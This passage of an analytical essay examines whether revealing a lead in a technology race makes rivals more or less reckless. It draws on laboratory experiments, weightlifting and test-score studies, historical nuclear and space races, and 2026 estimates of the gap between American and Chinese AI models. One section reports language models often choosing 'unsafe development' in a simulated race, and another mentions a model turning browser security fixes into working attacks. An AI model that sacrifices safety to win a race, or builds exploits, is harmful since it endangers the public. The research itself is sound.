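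At the highest risk, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 7 each. But in a nine-round race against someone who always played safely, a single unsafe choice was enough to win by half a step. That choice carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Luck played no part in who finished first, so the race resembles the Armstrong model, in which a tiny cut in safety can decide the outcome between close rivals.

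### Responses to the rival's last move and to the gap

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice (the probability of an unsafe choice divided by the probability of a safe one).

The clearest pattern was that people copied each other. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a person's odds of choosing it too were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. The effect is less certain in the regression planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall. There the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057).

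The coefficient for a one-step lead was −0.296 (p = 0.048). A lead of this size multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by 0.74, so a 50 percent chance becomes 43 percent. To gain it, a player had to make two more unsafe choices than the rival. The result is fragile, because the coefficient is no longer significant (−0.238, p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each person's first-round choice.

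It also applies only when both players had just chosen safe development. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives the effect of a one-step lead in the other cases.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both safe | × 0.74 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | × 1.19 |
| Both unsafe | × 1.23 |

Players who had just chosen unsafe development were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. A simpler regression in the paper, which estimates one effect of position for all four cases, gives a small and statistically insignificant coefficient of 0.065. The paper reports more unsafe play among people who were behind, but its regressions don't support the general claim in its title that falling behind drives unsafe development.

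One likely reason for the mixed pattern is that people who preferred unsafe development got ahead by choosing it and then kept choosing it. The rules also gave laggards a reason to be reckless other than fear of losing. Setbacks did not affect losers, so someone who expected to lose could earn more in each round by playing unsafely, with almost no risk.

Both players could always see each other's positions and previous choices. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a visible gap, but not whether hiding the gap would make them safer. Each player also bore only their own risk, so a reckless winner did not harm the loser.

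### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. The team, which included both researchers from the human experiment, compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people.

The models differed far more from each other than the three groups of people did. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical program to predict each population's next choice and measured how much it relied on different facts. The table shows the results for people and five of the models.

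| Players | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Reliance on rival's last choice | Reliance on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development almost as often as people did, but its choices had little connection with what its rival had just done. These percentages are rough, since the program predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance and was no better than chance at distinguishing GPT-5-nano's safe choices from its unsafe ones. The table leaves out Claude Opus 5 because the model and its rival, another copy, both played unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The program therefore couldn't separate a response to the rival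 from a response to the risk.

People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while every record from Claude Opus 5 belonged to one of two.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was behind, 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When its instructions described a company executive willing to take large risks, the order reversed, with 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the same selection effect as in the race with human players, since the copies that played unsafely most often would tend to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to its position.

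The description of the executive mattered much more than standing did. Changing it from most cautious to boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play (−0.015).

It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the players' positions only 22 percent of the time. In another test, its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present identical rules. Researchers who use language models to simulate rival governments therefore risk measuring the effect of the instructions' wording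 instead of the effect of a visible lead.

### Hiding the score from some competitors

*Feedback and Incentives* (Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval, 2009) tested the effect of showing competitors the score, using 208 students in Lyon. They worked in pairs, each spending 20 minutes adding up sets of four two-digit numbers. In the tournament version, the student with more correct answers won €17 and the other won nothing. Some students never saw their rival's score while they worked, some saw it once at the halfway point, and the rest saw it throughout. Students who thought they could no longer win could stop and read a newspaper.

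Students who were behind almost never quit. Those who went on to lose attempted 77 sums on average if they could always see the score and 83 if they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.183). But they got 20.4 percent of their answers wrong when they could see the score, compared with 12.5 percent when they couldn't. Their correct answers fell from about 73 to 61 when the score was visible. The winners' scores hardly changed, so the average winning margin doubled from 15 to 30.

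The losers worked at about the same speed but with less care. Stress, which Eriksson and colleagues suggest as a cause, explains this better than a deliberate gamble does, because much the same happened when students had no money to gain by overtaking anyone. In that version, each student earned 10 cents for every correct answer whatever the other student did, yet the error rate of the lower scorer in each pair rose from 12.5 to 18.9 percent when both could always see the score. If the same is true of engineers, a visible deficit could make a project less safe even if its managers never decided to take more risks.

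A single report seems to have had a weaker effect than constant feedback, although the evidence is less clear. Overall, all students in the tournament got 10.7 percent of answers wrong with no feedback, 13.0 percent with one report at halfway and 13.8 percent with constant feedback. Only the increase with constant feedback was statistically significant. A public takeover of an AI project would be more like the report at halfway, unless the government kept publishing the project's results.

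Visibility may affect quitting more when a contest is physically demanding. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2005) in which students ran races for money, either side by side or separately. Fewer quit when they ran separately, and none quit unless the incentives were strong. This gives some support to the patent-race models in which a laggard drops out because it can see the leader, although a runner who quits also avoids an exhausting lap.

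Letting competitors watch each other can also encourage restraint. Eriksson and colleagues also cite research by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) on workers whose pay depended on their performance relative to their colleagues, so that a worker who sped up reduced everyone else's pay. The workers took this harm into account only if they could monitor each other. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms hold back because their rivals would see them speed up. But colleagues probably care about each other more than rival states do, and have more ways to punish someone who speeds up.

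### Just behind and far behind

Whether a laggard takes risks could depend on how far behind it is. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, examined this among weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and only the best successful attempt of each type counts. Lifters must announce the weight before each attempt, which lets researchers separate the risk they meant to take from how well they performed. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different ranks within a competition, so that differences in ability wouldn't distort the results.

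Lifters took the fewest risks when they were in first place. In sixth place, they attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates in the paper put the difference at 0.65 to 0.89 kilograms. Below sixth place, lifters became more cautious again, and from about seventeenth place down they took no more risk than leaders did. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that lifters this far down have too little chance of catching up for a heavier weight to be worth trying.

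The prizes also seem to have mattered. The biggest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place (0.40 kilograms) and between third and fourth (0.24 kilograms), where a lifter just misses a medal. This fits the model by Stafford and his co-authors, in which a laggard gambles if it has a reasonable chance of winning and holds back otherwise. But rank is a poor guide to the size of a gap, since a state with only one serious rival is in second place whether it is a month or ten years behind. These results therefore don't show how large a lead would have to be before the laggard stopped gambling.

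A lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed with a given weight than the same lifter in first place, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of leading. In Lyon, however, the losers made more mistakes when they could see the score. Visible standings may therefore harm performance, but the studies differ on whether they harm the leader or those behind.

Genakos and Pagliero conclude that disclosing the rankings makes those just behind the leaders take more risks. Their evidence only partly supports this. The pattern must depend on the rankings being visible, since lifters who didn't know their rank couldn't respond to it. But every athlete they studied could see the scoreboard, so the study can't show how much risk lifters would take if organisers hid the rankings. Overall risk could fall if everyone became as cautious as the leaders are now, or rise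 if everyone took as many risks as lifters in sixth place do now. The AI race experiment leaves the same question open.

Mutual funds may behave in a similar way. Genakos and Pagliero cite studies by Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and by Chevalier and Ellison (1997), which found that funds with poor results by mid-year went on to make more volatile investments. Investors bear most of the losses if such a gamble fails. Mutual funds are a little closer to an AI race than weightlifting is, since the laggard puts others at risk, but its failure doesn't ruin the leading fund.

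### From contestants to states

Higher stakes alone probably wouldn't make a laggard cautious. The low stakes in the laboratory are a reason for doubt, because participants in the AI race could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work and might have played recklessly out of boredom or curiosity. But weightlifters compete for medals, sponsorship and sometimes government jobs, and those just behind the leaders still take more risks.

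A more serious problem is that a competitor's gamble in these contests can't destroy what its rivals have; when a lifter fails, the others keep their results. A state that rushed out an unsafe AI system could lose everything along with its rival, which should make it more cautious than a lifter in sixth place. But it might fear defeat far more than a student fears losing €17. None of these studies varies enmity, so they don't show whether a frightened state would accept a high risk of disaster or prefer to lose.

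The evidence on quitting is weak for a similar reason. The students in Lyon gained only time to read a newspaper by giving up, so it isn't surprising that they carried on. A state that stopped competing for first place could save a great deal of money but might lose some of its security. We can learn little from the students about how a government would weigh the savings against that risk.

A government can also consult experts and take months over a choice that participants in the AI race experiment had two minutes to make. It is therefore less likely to copy a rival's last move without thinking, though it may still copy it on purpose. The effect of stress on careful work might apply better to states, because the people who test AI systems are individuals with deadlines, and they would know if their country was behind.

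Contestants in these studies could also trust the score. A rival state would have to judge how much a takeover revealed about the project's capabilities, and might suspect a bluff. States may therefore respond less to a claim they can't check than people do to an accurate scoreboard.

A modified version of the AI race experiment could test the effect of disclosure more directly. Researchers could let only half of the pairs see each other's positions, and hide the rival's choices from everyone so that players responded only to the gap. A setback could wipe out both players' earnings instead of only the winner's. Varying how much the loser received when the winner avoided a setback would show whether people with more to lose from defeat were more likely to gamble when they could see that they were behind.

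## Historical races in which a lead was shown or hidden

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four past races between states by how far the laggard trailed a capable leader and whether the gap was public. They then judge how much risk the laggard took.

| Case | Gap | Information | Laggard's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US response to Soviet missile claims, 1957–61 | Large | Private | High |
| US response to Sputnik, 1957 | Small | Public | High |
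| States in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low |
| South Africa's secret bomb, 1971–91 | Small | Private | Low |

The pattern matches their model, in which revealing a gap calms a race only if the gap is wide. But official records and historians contradict several of these entries. Also, "risk" here mostly means that a state built weapons faster, not that it took fewer precautions.

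### The missile gap

After the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, the United States believed it was far behind in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can reach one superpower from the other, and rushed to build its own.

In fact, the United States was ahead. It never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first American ICBM was ready in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961. The United States then had about 40.

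American agencies disagreed about the size of the Soviet missile force. A memorandum from May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, lists the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961: 50 missiles according to the army and navy, 150 according to the CIA and 200 according to the air force. The air force had an interest in a high figure because it would have received many of the American missiles built in response. British analysts made more accurate estimates from much the same evidence.

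The Soviet leaders knew they were behind. Tim Naftali, a historian on the JFK Library panel, says they hid it because they feared the United States would take advantage of their weakness. Another panellist, John Prados, says they had a spy on the staff of the US Joint Chiefs with access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could check whether his bluff was working.

This episode therefore doesn't fit the model's private-information case, in which both sides know the true odds. One side knew a good deal about both forces and deceived the other, which wrongly believed it was behind, and the model has no way to represent such a bluff.

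Emery-Xu and colleagues also draw two incompatible lessons from the episode. They suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims, which it couldn't do because it had only four missiles. Later they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its capabilities, which would have shown that it was weak. The second suggestion is more plausible, but it concerns a laggard revealing its weakness, so it tells us little about what happens when a leader reveals its strength.

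There is also little evidence that the United States skimped on safety. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the sprint brought forward the age of ICBMs, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. This danger is serious, but it comes from having the weapons, however carefully they are built. Emery-Xu and his co-authors distinguish races to invent a technology, which their model describes, from races to accumulate weapons. The missile race after 1959 was largely a race to accumulate weapons.

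### When the American lead came to light

The end of the missile gap is more relevant to a revealed lead than its beginning. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960, but according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that Siberia held no hidden missile force did not come until late 1961. That September, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) records. The air force dissented and put the number at about 50.

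In the same month, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed increasing the combined number of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. The draft still assumed 25 to 50 Soviet launchers. By November, Kennedy's advisers had considered the plan in light of the newer estimates. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of them thought the plan exceeded the country's military needs. For example, they asked whether 29 missile submarines would be enough instead of 41.

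Learning that it was ahead slowed the United States down a little. McNamara wanted to order 100 more of the new Minuteman missiles in the coming year, while the air force wanted 600. He was confident that he would discover any large Soviet build-up in time to respond, although a new Minuteman took about 26 months to deliver. His reasoning resembles that in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a competitor can hold back if it will see its rival speed up. But he expanded the factories' capacity as a precaution, and the 600 Minutemen already on order went ahead. Taylor warned that the public had come to believe that security required ever more missiles.

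In July 1961, military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise nuclear attack, according to The American Prospect (1994). Some air force and CIA leaders apparently believed that the United States would have a large enough lead in late 1963 for such an attack to succeed. Race models usually treat a safe lead as a reason for the leader to relax, and leave out the possibility that it will use the lead to attack. A laggard that fears an attack has a reason to hurry even if it has no hope of winning.

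In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. This is one of the clearest examples of the leader in a race openly showing a hostile rival how far behind the rival was.

The Soviet Union didn't concede, and the following year it began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, which led to a crisis that brought the two countries close to war. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) judged that Soviet leaders were unwilling to accept inferiority, but would try to offset the American advantage by other means rather than match it weapon for weapon. By October 1963, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the State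 Department.

The speech probably didn't cause this build-up. A month before it, the State Department estimate already put the Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, because the Soviet Union had decided in about 1958 to deploy few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for better ones. The speech may have contributed more to the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. This resembles the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a hostile laggard gambles with whatever it already has. But historians still disagree about whether Khrushchev mainly wanted to correct the nuclear balance or to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

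### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the launch surprised American policymakers and that visibly losing a close race made them speed up.

In 1954 a senior CIA official judged that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of putting a satellite into orbit. American Heritage argues that the United States was ahead in both missiles and space when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

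But the launch surprised the American public much more than it surprised the government. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, show that US intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so before the end of the year. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration chose the navy's Vanguard programme over an army proposal to use an existing rocket, although Vanguard would take a year longer. Vanguard carried better scientific instruments and kept the satellite separate from military missile work.

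The US government knew its rival was close but decided not to hurry, which is the opposite of what the table suggests. Eisenhower thought it would matter little if the Soviet Union launched first, and this explains the decision better than a lack of information does. In the Armstrong model, a competitor with low enmity can also remain careful in a close race.

The public thought differently, and their alarm made losing damaging for the government. A Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in December 1957, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit at the end of January, on a rocket derived from the one the army had proposed. Barnhart (2021), in *The Dynamics of Prestige Races*, objects that explanations of such races focus almost exclusively on security, and offers prestige as another motive. If prestige drove the American response, a government that displays its lead may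 provoke a rival that the technology doesn't threaten.

Sputnik also contributed to the American belief in a missile gap. The rocket that launched it was the Soviet Union's first ICBM, and Ryan and Keeley quote Eisenhower's staff secretary as saying that the satellite mattered for what it revealed about Soviet missiles. The launch showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but many Americans also took it as evidence of a large missile force that didn't exist. A rival could similarly overestimate an AI project if a public event proved only that one impressive system existed.

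### States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for civilian nuclear help. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most of these states hold back because everyone knows they are too far behind for a race to be worthwhile.

It is hard to tell how much the gap itself contributed. Some members had powerful allies who promised to defend them, others feared sanctions, and many had never wanted a bomb. The prize also differs from the one in the model, because a state can benefit from being the tenth to build nuclear weapons. The treaty fits the patent-race models better, because firms in those models can drop out. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that adding this choice to their model might explain why most countries never tried to build a bomb.

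Argentina and Brazil, cited as capable states that held back, are poor examples. Both ran secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and neither joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1990s. Each worried mainly about the other, and their capabilities were fairly close. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Their restraint is therefore better evidence for the models in which rivals watch each other's conduct, although their recent return to civilian rule and shortage of money may also have contributed.

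North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Throughout that time, it was publicly known to be far behind the United States in nuclear capability. Emery-Xu and his co-authors attribute its behaviour to high enmity. That explanation is reasonable, but if a wide, publicly known gap restrains only states that aren't very hostile, it offers little reassurance about the most hostile ones.

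### South Africa's secret bomb

South Africa began its nuclear explosives programme in 1971, completed its first device in 1979 and had six when it ended the programme in about 1990. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this publicly in 1993. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the 1979 device thermonuclear, but South Africa built simpler fission bombs.

The gap in South Africa's case has been described as small, but it isn't clear which gap is meant. The gap was large on either comparison, since South Africa was far behind the superpowers, which had tens of thousands of warheads, and far ahead of its African neighbours, which had no bomb programmes.

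South Africa's nuclear weapons program wasn't completely secret, because the governments best able to punish the country suspected what it was doing. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from both superpowers. The United States also stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors credit secrecy with preventing a regional race. It may have helped, but the neighbouring states could hardly have built a bomb even if they had known the truth. A comparison with a rival that could have responded would be more useful. "Low risk" here also refers only to the lack of a reaction abroad, not to whether South African engineers took precautions.

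### The Soviet bomb project after Hiroshima

Of the four cases, only the later history of the missile gap involves a leader that openly displays a large lead to a hostile rival. An example outside the four is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, which displayed such a lead through extreme violence.

The Soviet Union already had a small bomb project and knew a good deal about the American one from spies. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government put the project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and gave the project priority for the country's resources. The first reactor at the Mayak plutonium works in the Urals started up in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that spying probably saved the Soviet project a year or two.

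The Soviet plutonium program is the strongest evidence that a laggard may cut corners after seeing a lead. Early in 1949, faults in the reactor forced its operators to remove the fuel. Uranium was so scarce that they salvaged it for reuse, which exposed many workers to intense radiation. Soviet specialists reported around 1990 that the average dose was about 0.9 sieverts for reactor workers in 1949 and about 1.1 sieverts in 1951 for workers in the plant that extracted the plutonium. The usual limit today is an average of 0.02 sieverts a year.

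Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak also discharged about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. About 95 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951.

Most of that pollution, and the highest doses in the plutonium plant, therefore came after the first successful test. Soviet leaders still had far fewer bombs than the United States, so they may have felt they were still racing. But the timing also suggests their disregard for safety didn't depend on a particular deadline. The government used prisoners to build Mayak and was careless with their lives on many other projects. Scientists then also knew less about the effects of long exposure to radiation. Hanford, the American plutonium works, released radioactive waste into the Columbia River too, although its workers received much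 lower doses.

The Soviet Union, the laggard, was cautious in its technical choices. Beria insisted that the first bomb copy the American design, which had already worked, although Soviet physicists had a better one of their own. As in the Stafford model, extra knowledge made the laggard safer, because stolen information helped the Soviet Union catch up without the greater risk of an untested design.

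The Soviet response fits a model in which a hostile laggard keeps racing. But the harm at Mayak fell on Soviet citizens and didn't threaten the United States, whereas a disaster in the race models harms all the competitors. A state willing to poison its own workers might have been more careful with a technology that could also have destroyed its leaders.

Hiroshima showed both that the United States had a working bomb and that it would use it on cities. Stalin's spies would have told him that the bomb worked even without the bombing. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of seeing the American lead from the effect of seeing how the United States used it.

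### The race to the Moon

In May 1961 Kennedy publicly committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. The Soviet government didn't approve its own landing programme until August 1964. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that NASA received more than 4 percent of the US federal budget from 1964 to 1966.

The Soviet programme depended on the N1, a huge rocket with 30 engines in its first stage. To save time and money, its designers never built a stand for firing the complete stage on the ground. They tested sample engines separately, and all 30 were first fired together on the first flight. NASA, by contrast, fired the Saturn V's five first-stage engines together on the ground in 1965, more than two years before the rocket flew.

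American astronauts orbited the Moon in December 1968. The Soviet Union launched its N1 Moon rocket four times, always without a crew, and every launch failed. The first, on 21 February 1969, failed after about a minute. The second, on 3 July, fell back and destroyed its launch pad, 17 days before the Apollo 11 landing. The other two failed in June 1971 and November 1972. The Soviet government suspended the programme in 1974 and formally cancelled it in 1976.

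The Soviet Moon programme fits the Stafford model and the patent-race models less well than it first appears to. The Soviet Union seemed to gamble while it could still win and give up after it had lost, which would fit both because being second to the Moon was worth much less than being second to build an atomic bomb. But the designers decided against the test stand early in the programme, when the Soviet Union still held most of the records in human spaceflight, so they can't have been reacting to the successes of Apollo. They were already short of time and money, and would have been tempted to save both even if NASA had kept its progress secret. A feud between the leading rocket designers and the death in 1966 of Sergei Korolev, who led the N1 project, made matters worse.

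The Soviet Union also kept launching its N1 rocket for more than three years after Apollo 11 beat it to the Moon, while claiming in public that it had never been in a race. It had spent a great deal on the rocket and hoped to use it for later missions. A state that privately concedes an AI race might likewise keep its project running for other reasons, and the leader would find it hard to tell whether its rival was still racing.

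The leader also cut corners. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three American astronauts in a spacecraft filled with pure oxygen and flammable materials. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of the dangers of a space race, but that accident happened in 1986, more than 16 years after the first Moon landing.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany fell behind

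If a leader rushes because it fears a rival whose progress it does not know, it should be able to slow down once it learns that the rival is far behind. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, offers a test of this because fear of a German bomb was an important reason for starting it.

In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of the year, but very few others did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb on 16 July. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, for the claim that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost.

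They also quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, who died in 1945, but their source is a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*. Einstein had encouraged the government to study the bomb but had no part in building it, so his regret doesn't show what those in charge would have done.

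The evidence from the Manhattan Project counts against the simple idea that a leader relaxes once it knows it has a large lead. It doesn't refute the Armstrong model, because the project had other purposes by then. The United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The government had also spent about $2 billion and wanted a result that would justify the expense. A government that took over an AI project to beat one rival might have similar reasons to continue at full speed after that rival dropped out.

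The German case is some evidence for keeping a lead secret. German scientists didn't know they were behind. When captured physicists heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it, because they had thought their own work was more advanced. The German authorities had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full industrial programme, and might have reconsidered if they had known how much the Americans were investing. However, they doubted that anyone could finish a bomb before the war ended, and Germany had few resources to spare.

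### Problems with learning from these cases

These cases are too few and too dependent on one another to test the models. The United States or the Soviet Union was central to almost all of them, and Sputnik led to both the missile gap and the race to the Moon.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors present their four cases as illustrations, and chose them knowing how each had ended. Anyone who knows that a race was dangerous may be inclined to describe the gap in capabilities to fit the model. To reduce this problem, researchers could list all technological rivalries and ask historians to judge the gap in each, and what each side knew about it, before anyone looked at the outcomes. They would also need to record skipped tests and accidents separately from spending and numbers of weapons.

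Motives are harder still to establish. Khrushchev's son recalled asking why his father exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles. "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power," Khrushchev replied, as the Arms Control Association quotes him. The explanation is believable, but it comes from his son's memoir. The American documents from 1961 are better evidence of what officials thought at the time, though officials also write memoranda to win arguments about budgets. For the Soviet decisions on Cuba and the N1, much of the evidence is what participants said many years later, when they knew the outcomes.

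## What AI developers know of each other, and safety policies that depend on it

At the end of 2026, AI developers know a good deal about their rivals' released models and much less about unreleased ones. None of the three pure information cases fits this exactly. Between the United States and China, this is closer to public information, because both sides know which country leads and roughly by how much. Among the leading American companies, it is closer to private information, because their released models are so evenly matched that an unreleased one could change the ranking.

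### How far apart the released models are

Most estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are mostly Chinese, so the estimates also give a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, counting a statistical tie as catching up. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

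The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

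The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a wider gap in general ability. In May it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, where every leading model scores above 90 percent. But it scored 44 percent on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where Opus 4.6 scored 60. Developers can tune a model for published tests but not for ones they have never seen. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through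 outside hosting companies that may degrade them. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself, so this probably doesn't explain its result.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used a similar method. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a new figure for cyber skills, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. The table lists these estimates.

| Source and month (2026) | Ability tested | Lag |
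|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The October figure doesn't prove that the gap is growing, because Epoch AI and the two institutes use different tests. Reports from the autumn disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench test, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. But a gap of 3 percent on one test can't be converted into months, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026)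 suggests that the lag could reach nine months because of American export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs.

A developer several months behind the leader can still have a dangerous technology. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A lag measured in months doesn't show what a laggard could already deploy, which matters in the Stafford model.

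### What a lead in months means in the Armstrong model

In the Armstrong model, one unit of capability is what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. To apply the model to a lead measured in months, we have to know how many months dropping them would save.

Suppose dropping all precautions would save a year, enmity is 0.9 and luck plays no part. The leader's safety level, Δ/e, is then 0.37 with a four-month lead and 0.74 with an eight-month one, so the risk of disaster is 63 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second. Epoch AI and CAISI published those two estimates of the lead in the same month. If dropping all precautions saved only three months, though, the leader could take full precautions with either lead.

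Testing before release seems to take weeks, so a Chinese developer couldn't close a six-month gap just by skipping it. Other precautions, such as postponing a training run or giving computing power to safety research, may slow a developer much more. The Chinese developer also has far less computing power to redirect. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China.

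The gaps between the top American companies are much smaller. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. The margins of error span about ten points and largely overlap. An eight-point gap corresponds to a lag of four to six months, so a two-point gap corresponds to about four to six weeks, which is short enough for skipped tests to matter.

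### What stays hidden

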